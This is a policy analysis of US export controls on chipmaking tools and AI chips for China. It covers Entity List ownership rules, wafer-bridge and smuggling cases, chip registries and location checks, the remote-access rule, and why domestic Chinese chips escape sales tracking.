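A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to put on the Entity List. It adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote, according to the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025). To add a company, it also needs "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to think the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Exporters then check their customers against the published names.

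While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a listing covers a company's branches in the same country, even if they trade under another name, but not its legally separate subsidiaries.

Suppose a chipmaker on the Entity List wants to buy an American etching machine. It needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse, so its backers set up a second company with its own registration, a building next door and a plan to make 28-nanometre chips for cars. The toolmaker checks the new company's name against the list, doesn't find it and ships the machine.

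Two other US rules could still stop the sale. One requires a licence to sell certain tools to any buyer in China. The other requires a licence if the seller knows that the fab makes advanced chips, whoever owns it. But many etching, deposition and cleaning machines work for both old and new processes, and the seller may know only what the buyer has declared.

BIS acknowledged in the Affiliates Rule that it kept having to publish new rules to add affiliates of companies it had already listed, and that those companies could respond by creating more affiliates.

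The list also falls behind for political reasons. By June 2026 the committee had approved adding more than 100 companies to the list that BIS had not yet added, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. One was the memory maker CXMT. A source told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

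BIS added companies to its trade restrictions list on 23 November 2026, for the first time since October 2025, according to SANA's *الولايات المتحدة تدرج "ميغاسبيد" وشركة تابعة لـ"علي بابا" على قائمة القيود التجارية* (2026). BIS named seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, none of them a Chinese fab, over suspected diversion of advanced computing technology.

Some listings also cover more goods than others. In December 2024, BIS added 140 entities, most of them in China, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). But Kyle's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* (2025) reports that only 16 entities received the stricter "Footnote 5" designation. That footnote extends US licensing to some tools made abroad.

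The December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) gives even Footnote 5 a large exemption, so it doesn't extend US licensing to tools that Dutch or Japanese companies ship from their home countries. ASML's scanner sales to a listed fab therefore depend mainly on what the Dutch government allows.

### The SMIC wafer bridge

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two neighbouring SMIC fabs. One is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic chips. The other is unlisted because it officially runs only older processes, and it can import many tools that the first can't. A wafer bridge, an enclosed passage with an automated overhead track, carries wafers between them.

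The bridge would let the listed fab use its neighbour's tools without moving them. A half-finished wafer could cross the bridge, go through an etcher on the other side and come back for its next layer. The toolmaker's records would still be correct, since the etcher would be at its buyer's address.

This could seriously distort an estimate of SMIC's output, because in late 2024 the company was reportedly short of etchers and other tools but not of scanners. If a shortage of etchers limits the listed fab to 20,000 wafers a month, and the unlisted fab has half as many etchers to spare, the listed fab could use them to make 30,000 wafers a month without adding any machines.

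There is no public evidence that this has happened. Patel and his co-authors document the bridge and ask whether readers believe the fabs share nothing, but they don't report any wafers crossing it for advanced production. A chipmaker could also build a bridge for ordinary reasons, such as balancing work between two lines that make older chips. Still, an exporter who sells to the unlisted fab can't rule out that the bridge is used for advanced production.

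Five weeks after that report, in December 2024, BIS issued a rule requiring exporters to treat two buildings as one facility if a bridge, tunnel or other link connects them and advanced chips are made in either. The only exception is if BIS has given a written opinion that the fab in question doesn't make advanced chips.

The same rule lists other warning signs that don't depend on ownership. Exporters should investigate if a fab that makes older chips orders tools it wouldn't need for them, or if a new customer's managers or lead engineers also work for a listed company. They should also be suspicious if a new customer requests a tool that the supplier designed for a company now on the list.

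These checks are useful, but they depend on what the exporter can find out. The bridge provision also doesn't cover two fabs that are across the street from each other but not physically connected, even though a lorry could carry tools or sealed boxes of wafers between them.

### Which fabs does Huawei control?

Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei, which is itself listed, controls a network of fabs, toolmakers and materials companies, many of which were still unlisted in October 2024. They estimated that the network's fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year, up from almost nothing in 2022, making the network the world's fourth-largest buyer.

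That estimate depends on which companies belong to the network. Patel and colleagues worked from a corporate family tree that they call incomplete, and they point to similar claims by Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg and a US congressional committee. "Control" could mean that Huawei owns most of a company, supplies its engineers, or is its only important customer, and a share register would show only the first of these.

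| Company | What it makes | What is documented | What is alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | Advanced logic chips | On the Entity List by October 2024 | Huawei controls it |
| Pengjin | Gallium nitride chips | Site across the street from PXW; unlisted in October 2024 | Part of Huawei's network; could share tools with PXW |
| Pensun | Chips | Fab next to a SMIC site; unlisted in October 2024 | Resold American tools that ended up at SMIC |
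| SwaySure | Memory | Works on a new type of DRAM | Affiliated with Huawei |
| SiCarrier | Chipmaking tools | Its offshoot Yuliangsheng supplied a scanner that SMIC is testing | Close ties to Huawei, which denies any affiliation |
| Aishengna | Immersion scanners | Two state-owned shareholders; same address as Yuliangsheng | Took in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE |

None of the documented facts in the table shows that Huawei owns half of any of these companies. For several, the public evidence is mostly about location, which is weak evidence because chip companies often cluster in the same industrial parks. The case against Pensun is stronger because CSIS's sources described where its tools went.

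Aishengna is the hardest kind of case for an ownership list. Its registered owners are state bodies, so even a complete and accurate share register wouldn't show whether Huawei directs its work.

BIS listed some of these companies in December 2024, when SwaySure, Pensun and SiEn were among its 140 additions. But a listing can only stop future purchases, so it did not affect the machines that Pensun and SiEn had allegedly resold to SMIC.

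### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

The Affiliates Rule's 50% ownership test would have made many of these separate listings unnecessary. BIS copied the test from US financial sanctions, so many exporters already had some experience with it.

Stakes held by different listed parties count together. National Law Review gives the example of two listed companies owning 30% and 20% of a business, which add up to exactly 50% and trigger the rule. If the owners face different restrictions, the stricter set generally applies, even if it comes from the owner with the smaller stake.

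Indirect stakes count too. In BIS's example, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of Company C, which makes C subject to the rule. C owns half of Company D, so D is also covered, although A and B have an economic interest of only 25% in it. If D owned half of another company, that company would be covered too, although A and B's interest in it would be only 12.5%. But if C cut its stake in D to 49%, the rule would no longer cover D or anything covered only through D.

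The results for a fab can therefore look odd:

| Owners of the fab | Share that counts | Does the rule apply automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed firms with 30% and 20%; private investors with 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Two listed firms with 30% and 19%; private investors with 51% | 49% | No |
| A company already covered by the rule with 50%; a city government with 50% | 50% | Yes |
| An unlisted state fund with 90%; a listed firm with 10% that takes all the chips | 10% | No |
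| An unlisted state fund with 100%; a listed firm that supplies the engineers and takes all the chips | 0% | No |

The last two cases matter most for substitution. A state can help a listed company without that company owning the fab. A public fund can pay for the building and tools, while the listed company provides the chip designs, lends its engineers and buys the output.

An exporter couldn't simply ignore such an arrangement, because BIS treats a large minority stake, shared board members or other significant ties as a warning sign that calls for further checks. If the exporter learned that the fab made advanced chips, it would need a licence regardless of who owned the fab. But if the fab said it used an older process and the checks found nothing else, the sale could go ahead.

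BIS could respond by listing the state fund. That would cover the last two fabs in the table, but not necessarily those backed by the Big Fund, which usually takes minority stakes. Its 33% stake in Changxin Xinqiao, for example, would trigger the rule only if other listed parties owned at least another 17%.

BIS also asked for comments on whether the 50% threshold should be lower. A 25% threshold would catch more joint ventures, but it would still miss the last two fabs if their owners stayed unlisted. BIS can add any company to the list by name at any level of ownership, but it would then again have to find fabs one by one.

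### The duty to investigate

The rule makes exporters responsible for finding out who owns their customers. They can face penalties for an illegal sale even if they didn't know it was illegal. Checking a customer's name against the government's screening list is no longer enough, because the list omits companies that the rule covers only through their owners.

BIS added Red Flag 29 for cases where the size of an ownership stake is unclear. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but doesn't know how much, it must find out before shipping. If it can't, it must apply for a licence or find an exemption that fits.

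The licence application would be useful to chip trackers because it would give BIS ownership information that it doesn't routinely collect now. The application has to name the listed owners, give their percentages and explain how the exporter worked them out, or describe what the exporter tried if it couldn't establish them. But BIS expected the Entity List change to add only about 170 applications a year across every industry, so the records would cover few fabs.

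The quality of ownership checks would also depend on Chinese company records and the customer's own statements. China's 2026 supply-chain decree gives local researchers reason to be careful about asking further questions. An honest exporter could do everything BIS expects and still miss a private agreement in which one shareholder holds shares for another.

### Six weeks in force, then suspended

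The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and applied for six weeks. At a summit in Busan on 30 October, the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals (Mondaq, *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended the rule for one year from 10 November.

In September 2026 the two governments extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the rule's suspension to the same date. The rule will return then unless the bureau acts again.

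Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues during the suspension. That looks doubtful, because the suspension covers the Affiliates Rule's changes to part 732 of the export regulations, where BIS put Red Flag 29. The older warnings about bridges, mismatched tools and overlapping managers still apply.

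The long pause also weakens the rule. A listed company with exactly 50% of a fab will have had 14 months to sell a small stake to a state fund, and it has little reason to publicise the sale. National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool in trade talks. Exporters therefore can't be sure how long it would last if it returned, and a chip tracker can't rely on it for a steady supply of ownership records.

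### Owner, facility or country?

Governments could instead base controls on what a particular fab makes, or apply them to a whole country. The three approaches require different information from whoever is monitoring:

| Basis of control | What the monitor must know | How a fab could avoid it | Cost to ordinary chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who owns each buyer, through every layer | Put the shares in an unlisted fund | Ownership checks on customers; harmless subsidiaries may lose suppliers |
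| Facility | What each building makes and which buildings share work | Misstate the process, or move tools and wafers later | Lower, if fabs making older chips can prove it |
| Country | Where the tool is going and what it can do | Buy through another country or import the parts separately | Highest, because it includes fabs that make chips for cars and appliances |

Facility controls come closest to addressing what a fab can make, which is what matters for tracking chips. US rules already include some. For logic chips, BIS counts a process as advanced if it is in the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or uses non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the chip. Trade Compliance Resource Hub reports that BIS also exempted certain listed fabs that don't currently make advanced chips, so that they can still buy some equipment. The MATCH Act takes a related approach by listing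 covered facilities.

Keeping up is difficult because a fab can change what it makes or how it describes its products. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT's main memory process fell under the 2022 controls but escaped them in 2023, after BIS changed how it measured the spacing of lines on a chip. CXMT hadn't changed the underlying process, although it had started calling it 19 nanometres instead of 17 or 18.5.

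BIS has since moved to criteria that are harder to evade by relabeling. The December 2024 rule defines advanced DRAM by the area of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre. Anyone with a finished chip and the right laboratory equipment can check both. These measurements don't show where the chip was made, so someone has to inspect the fab, which a foreign inspector can't do without China's cooperation. Patel and colleagues argue that inspectors should also return regularly, because a company can move a tool or change its use after the first visit.

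Country controls require much less information, because the exporter doesn't have to trace owners or trust what a fab says about its process. The American Enterprise Institute recommends a presumption of denial for advanced lithography exports to all of China, based on measurable features of the machine such as its light source and how accurately it lines up each layer. It argues that officials would also no longer have to prove what a buyer intended.

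A version of the country test already applies to computing power. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if it uses a data centre elsewhere. The rule doesn't depend on a list, so ownership through an unlisted Chinese state fund would not exempt a company. National Law Review notes that data centres are still expected to check their customers' direct and indirect owners, which is a lot of work.

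Companies could try to evade country controls by buying tools through other countries or by importing parts and assembling them in China. The American Enterprise Institute considers this a real risk but points out that building a scanner from parts is far harder than buying a complete one. It proposes extending controls to the most important parts later.

### The case for narrower lists

The main argument for narrower controls is that China makes many ordinary chips. When BIS revised its tool controls in December 2024, it moved seven types of equipment out of a stricter category because fabs also use them for older processes. These included some etching, cleaning and less advanced DUV lithography machines. BIS concluded that these tools didn't justify licence requirements for the whole of China, so it focused on particular buyers instead.

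Broader controls would also reduce foreign toolmakers' sales and cause disputes with allies. The American Enterprise Institute supports such controls but expects serious friction with the Netherlands over ASML's lost revenue and probable retaliation from China. The Busan deal suggests that the concern about retaliation is realistic, since Beijing cared enough about even the Affiliates Rule to trade rare earth restrictions for its suspension.

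US controls that allies don't match can be self-defeating. If Japanese companies can sell a tool that American ones can't, the fab may still get its machine, and the record of the sale will be in Japan instead of the United States. Patel and colleagues want the United States and its allies to jointly restrict the tools that are harder to replace, but let Western companies compete to sell the simpler ones. They think toolmakers exaggerate the harm from controls, and point out that Applied Materials kept growing after losing access to what it estimated was more than 10% of the Chinese market.

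Patel and colleagues argue that governments should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because no one can control how a tool is used once it enters the country. If they are right, a narrow list will fail even if every name on it is correct. The resold tools at SMIC support their view for etching, deposition and inspection machines. Their view is less convincing for immersion scanners, which are much harder to move and often depend on ASML's engineers for maintenance. A list of facilities could therefore work reasonably well for scanners while failing for etchers.

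Tracking also depends on whether a government requires a licence or presumes that it will refuse one. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* draws this distinction for AI chips, and it applies equally to chipmaking tools. If a countrywide rule required a licence for every controlled foreign tool, and officials routinely approved licences for older fabs, they would learn each tool's buyer, model and declared site without searching for hidden owners. Ordinary chipmakers would face more paperwork and delays, but could keep buying. BIS would have far more applications to process, and it would still have no record of a Chinese-made etcher in the same fab.

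## What does sales tracking miss when buyers switch to domestic chips?

Sales tracking follows finished chips from the factory to the data centre, so in principle it could cover a fab that escapes every ownership list, without any knowledge of the fab's tools or shareholders. But it can only record chips whose makers and sellers take part, and by 2026 Chinese buyers were getting most of their AI chips from companies that don't report to any foreign government.

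### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry records each AI chip's maker, owner and location. The record begins when the maker gives the chip a unique number at the factory. In stronger versions, the maker also stores a secret key inside the chip. The chip can sign messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed them.

The packager then records which dies went into which chip and how many failed. Without a record of failures, a company could report working chips as scrap and sell them secretly. The designer or its distributor reports the first buyer, and each later owner reports any resale, loss or destruction, so one known party is always responsible for the chip.

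Inspectors also have to check that the chips are where their owners say. They can do this by visiting a data centre and comparing a random sample of serial numbers with the registry. The sample can be small. If an owner has secretly sold 5% of its 10,000 chips, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one missing chip.

A location check does part of this job remotely. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. That rules out mainland China, whose nearest point is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip could be far away or the network could be congested. The check also fails if someone copies the signing key out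 of the chip.

Yonadav Shavit described an early version of chip tracking in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training so that inspectors could later verify what a company had trained. He included supply-chain monitoring because the plan would fail if someone could gather a large stock of untracked chips. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald suggested a US registry with random inspections in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed their international registry, and Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined the timing check in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes starting tracking earlier, during fabrication.

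Most of these steps need help from the company that made the chip:

| Step | Who has to take part | For a Huawei chip made by SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Number and key | Designer and fab | Huawei could add them, but it would control the keys |
| Counts of dies and packages | Fab and packager | Only Chinese companies have the counts |
| First sale | Designer or distributor | Huawei knows the buyer but needn't tell a foreign registry |
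| Resale | Every later owner | The same applies to each Chinese owner |
| Inspection | Data-centre owner | Inspectors need China's permission, but little help from Huawei |
| Location check | Designer, for the key and software | Huawei would have to build it |

### How much of the market can a registry of Nvidia chips see?

Baptista and Pan report that IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia accounted for 678,000 of them, or 34%. A registry that recorded every Nvidia chip but no others would have missed about 1.33 million, or two-thirds of the total.

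Coverage had been much better a year earlier. IDC says Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% over the year, while shipments of all graphics processors (the type Nvidia makes) fell by 26% and those of other AI accelerators rose by nearly 80%. Calculating back from these changes gives Nvidia about 1.2 million of the roughly 1.9 million chips shipped in the first half of 2025, or 64%. The same registry would have lost almost half its coverage of new chips in a year, even with no mistakes in its records.

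Coverage of all the chips in use falls more slowly than coverage of new shipments, because older chips keep running. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million chips shipped in China in 2025, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Over the 18 months to June 2026, the Nvidia registry would have covered 48% of shipments.

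IDC's figures are estimates, and the published ones are slightly inconsistent, though not by enough to change the general picture. IDC attributes 95% of the chips that aren't graphics processors to Huawei, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon, which would be about 965,000 chips. But those companies' shares of the whole market add up to at most about 920,000 chips, after allowing for rounding.

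Other firms expect foreign companies to have a much smaller share in 2026:

| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nvidia's share of data-centre accelerators | 55% | 34% in the first half |
| TrendForce | Foreign share of high-end AI chips | 55% | about 10% (forecast) |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of AI accelerators | 40% | 8% (forecast) |

In December 2025, TrendForce expected Chinese companies to take about half the market in 2026. It also expected Chinese cloud companies to want Nvidia's H200 if exports went ahead (*China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200*, 2025). By August 2026 it had raised its forecast of the Chinese share to nearly 90%, and *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) describes H200 deliveries to China as still highly uncertain. A registry's coverage in China can evidently depend on whether two governments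 let one Nvidia product through.

TrendForce's forecast also implies weaker growth in the total market than IDC's. TrendForce expects shipments of chips from Chinese companies to grow by more than 83% while their share rises from 45% to nearly 90%. For both to be true, the total market would have to stay roughly flat or shrink by up to 8%, whereas IDC expects it to grow by 19%. The two firms are probably counting different sets of chips.

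Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites another TrendForce figure, a forecast of 5 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 83%. This figure is harder to use because the newspaper doesn't make clear whether it covers only Chinese companies' chips. If it does, the forecast is more than twice DIGITIMES's.

### Does coverage improve when measured in computing power?

A chip count gives a small processor for running chatbots the same weight as a large one for training them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100.

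IDC didn't say which Nvidia chips made up the 678,000, and their total computing power depends heavily on the mix. The table below assumes that Huawei's chips averaged 0.65 of an H100, between the older Ascend 910C and the newer 950, and that the other non-Nvidia chips averaged 0.3, which is a guess. Under these assumptions, the non-Nvidia chips add up to about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

| If Nvidia's chips were all | H100-equivalents each | Nvidia's total | Nvidia's share of computing power |
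|---|---|---|---|
| H20, a slower model for China | 0.15 | about 100,000 | 15% |
| H200 | 1 | 678,000 | 53% |
| B200, barred from China | about 2.3 | about 1.6 million | 72% |

The high share in the last row wouldn't help a tracker much. Smugglers would have brought in those B200s, so an ordinary sales registry would list them under a buyer in another country. The registry would undercount the chips in China even though its worldwide total was correct.

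Official sales may have covered almost none of the 678,000. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia didn't officially ship any new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, and in May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its Chinese market share at zero. IDC didn't say whether it included smuggled chips. It may also have counted less powerful models, or chips that distributors already had in stock. If Huang's description is accurate, a registry of official sales would have recorded very little new computing power in China that half-year, while Chinese companies kept adding their own.

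Some domestic chips are going into very large clusters. In July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon launched one that it says can support more than 100,000 domestically developed accelerators, Global Times reports. The number of chips actually installed could be lower. But Barnett had this scale in mind when he warned about untracked chips, and Nvidia's sales records would not cover this cluster.

### Can researchers match chips to their owners?

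Epoch AI has made the most detailed public attempt to work out who owns the world's AI chips. It estimates each chip designer's sales, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' reports and data on large data centres. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Google owns about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, so the Chinese total should be a little over 1 million.

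The method works best for companies that publish a lot. CoreWeave, a US cloud company, disclosed how many graphics processors it had when it went public and has since reported the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses these figures to estimate that CoreWeave had about 520,000 of the chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 507,000 to 534,000. Epoch AI then estimated that CoreWeave's deployed chips should have earned $4.93 billion in revenue that year, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported.

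There is no comparable estimate for any single Chinese company. Epoch AI groups Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips held by mainland buyers under "China", and it counts all of Huawei's Ascend chips there because it hasn't found evidence of significant sales abroad. This is a reasonable way to estimate a national total, but a regulator couldn't use it to find out whether the Ascends went to Alibaba, a telecoms company or a military laboratory.

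The April 2026 dataset also left out much of the Chinese industry. It included Huawei but no other Chinese designer, excluding T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon. By IDC's count, Huawei shipped 812,000 of about 1.65 million Chinese AI chips in 2025, so the dataset would miss about half of them. The missing share of computing power is probably smaller, because many of the other companies' chips are slower.

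Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much sales tracking covers of all the chips in China, not just new ones. Its median estimate is that Chinese customers had officially bought Nvidia chips equal to 400,000 H100s since 2022. It also estimates that smugglers brought in 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Adding these to the "China" group gives a total of about 1.3 to 2.6 million, so a perfect record of official Nvidia sales would cover 15% to 31% of the country's AI computing power. The true range would be somewhat lower, because the total omits chips from most Chinese designers.

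Developers' publications don't supply the information that sales tracking misses. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of top open models. Zhipu was the only notable developer whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Others, such as DeepSeek, reportedly use Ascends without saying so in their technical reports.

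Researchers have had some success studying individual sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that uses Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the site's estimated computing capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre. Such a study starts from a known data centre, so it can't show how many others exist.

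### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Sales tracking also misses some foreign-made chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US controls. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found a die that TSMC had made.

TSMC had made dies of that kind for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

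The teardown is strong evidence that Huawei's product contained a die made by TSMC, but it doesn't show how the die got there or what anyone at TSMC knew.

TSMC presumably recorded accurately how many wafers it made and which customer paid for them, but its records were wrong about who would use the chips. A registry would have had the same problem, because it would have listed the dies under Sophgo and relied on Sophgo to report any transfer. If the design belonged to Huawei, a location check wouldn't have helped either, since Huawei would have decided whether to include one.

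The size of the order might have raised suspicion. Analysts estimate it at 2 million or more large dies, which is a lot for a company not known as a major seller of AI chips. A registry could compare what a designer orders with what its known customers install, and investigate when most of the chips seem to be missing. TSMC could have done that check itself, but it had little reason to question a paying customer.

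### Smuggled servers and Megaspeed

Smugglers can also divert finished chips after an apparently ordinary sale. In 2026 US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over shipments of Nvidia servers to China worth at least $500 million, and possibly up to $2.5 billion. At $40,000 per chip, that would be 12,500 to 62,500 chips. The charges have not yet been tested in court.

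Epoch AI describes an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing chips may have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiries had found no sign of diversion.

BIS listed Megaspeed and other companies in November 2026. BIS can list a company without proof of smuggling, so the listing shows only that US officials took the suspicion seriously. It doesn't establish how many chips went missing, if any, or where they are now.

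A registry with inspections would have suited this case well. An inspector could have compared Nvidia's serial numbers with the chips in the racks, and a gap of tens of thousands would have been hard to explain as a clerical error. Chips still in boxes or in transit to another site could explain some of the gap, so owners would have to report transfers promptly.

Without such inspections, researchers have to rely on fragmentary evidence. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* draws partly on investigations of the resale market inside China, including interviews, sales contracts and photographs of the chips. It compares these with evidence of chips leaving the official supply chain, and notes that some chips probably appear in both sets. The highest figure in its final range is more than five times the lowest, while Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave is uncertain by about 3% either way. A chip's foreign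 origin is much less help in tracking it once it has left its official buyer.

### Would location checks push buyers towards Chinese chips?

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on controlled AI chips before export. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user. Location checks weren't among the main changes in BIS's November 2026 rule.

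Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed software that can show customers where their chips are. The software may help an honest company keep track of its equipment, but installing it is optional, so a smuggler would leave it out.

The Chinese government has objected to tracking features in exported chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited US lawmakers' calls for such features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off-switches. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

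This sequence is the best evidence that location checks could speed up substitution, but it is stronger evidence about the government than about buyers. Beijing already wanted companies to use domestic chips, so its concern about tracking may have been real or may have been a convenient argument for that policy. The H20 was also a slow chip by then, so buyers had other reasons to look elsewhere.

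Buyers' behaviour suggests that they still want Nvidia chips. They have paid smugglers for hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies need their government's approval to import even the models that US rules allow. But this doesn't show whether a mandatory location check would deter them, because they weren't choosing between chips with and without one. A better test would compare orders for the same Nvidia model before and after the check became compulsory, with China's purchasing rules unchanged. That comparison may never be possible, because Beijing would probably change the rules in response.

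Location checks could raise or lower the share of China's chips that official sales records cover. Suppose China has 100,000 foreign chips from official sales, 100,000 smuggled ones and 200,000 domestic ones, so the records cover 25% of the total. If the checks stopped all smuggling and those buyers replaced every lost chip with a domestic one, coverage would stay at 25%. If they couldn't find replacements, it would rise to 33%. But if the checks also led half the official buyers to switch to domestic chips, coverage would fall to 12.5% if the smuggled chips were replaced and about 17% if they weren't.

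### The November 2026 rule and rented chips

Someone other than the owner can use a chip without moving it from its registered location. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, and the registry will correctly list a Malaysian owner and address. Epoch AI's ownership figures also leave out such rentals, because they assign chips to the cloud company rather than its customers.

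US rules long left out rentals as well. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chip sales to Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence, even in third countries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore rent chips without the licence it would have needed to buy them.

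BIS narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's speed. It is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

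1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It is the same for the H200, which has the same processing speed. The H200 falls within the limit of 21,000 TPP that BIS set in January 2026 for chips it might allow into China case by case, as PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains. With the faster B200, the threshold is only about 330 chips.

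This threshold is low compared with the 10,000 or more chips that Barnett considers necessary for a frontier training run. Operators can't avoid it just by dividing the chips among buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one. If an operator provides Chinese customers with 700 H200s at each of two linked sites, the total is 1,400 and the requirement applies. If the sites are not linked, each falls below the threshold.

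A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of 15 unrelated operators, for a total of 10,500. It couldn't easily use them together to train one large model, but it could use them to run finished models or many smaller experiments. No operator would necessarily know that the company was renting from the others.

The rule also covers changes after the original sale. If a data centre starts with only European customers and later takes on large Chinese ones, the new use can require a licence. Operators that already provided more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether those earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

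Two other parts of the rule address the kinds of failure described above. BIS extended licence requirements to Singapore and four other countries, citing the risk of diversion, so a seller supplying a company like Megaspeed would now generally need a licence. Stricter checks on fabs and packagers also make it harder for a designer like Sophgo to get an advanced chip made without scrutiny. BIS presumes that such a chip is a controlled AI chip, and the ways to overcome that presumption now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

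These licences should give BIS a better record of where foreign chips are and which Chinese companies use large numbers of them abroad. BIS won't learn anything from them about Ascend clusters inside China. If a Chinese company loses access to 5,000 rented H200s in Malaysia and buys 10,000 Ascend 950s to replace them, it will have about the same rated computing power as before, but BIS will have no record of the Ascend chips.

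### What changes when China exports AI chips?

Chinese companies have sold their AI chips mostly at home so far, though they have tried to export them. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. BIS had just warned that it presumed Ascends to be subject to US law, which gave foreign buyers a reason to keep quiet about using them.

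A registry that includes only Nvidia and other non-Chinese designers would miss exports of Chinese chips. Its records for Malaysia or Saudi Arabia could be nearly complete today, but would become less so with each shipment from Huawei. Estimates of China's computing power would also be too high if analysts continued to assume that every Ascend chip went to a Chinese customer. If Huawei made 1 million chips and exported 200,000, that assumption would overstate the number in China by 25%.

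Exported Chinese chips would be easier to study than those that stay in China. The importing country's customs service would record the shipment, though perhaps only as servers or computer parts. The buyer's government could require it to register the chips, whether or not Huawei cooperated. Engineers could buy a few, take them apart and measure their speed and die size.

A sample of exported chips might even help estimate total production. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated how many tanks Germany was making from the serial numbers on captured ones. If a maker numbers its products in order from 1, and a random sample of *k* products has a highest number of *m*, a good estimate of the total is:

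total = *m* + *m* ÷ *k* − 1

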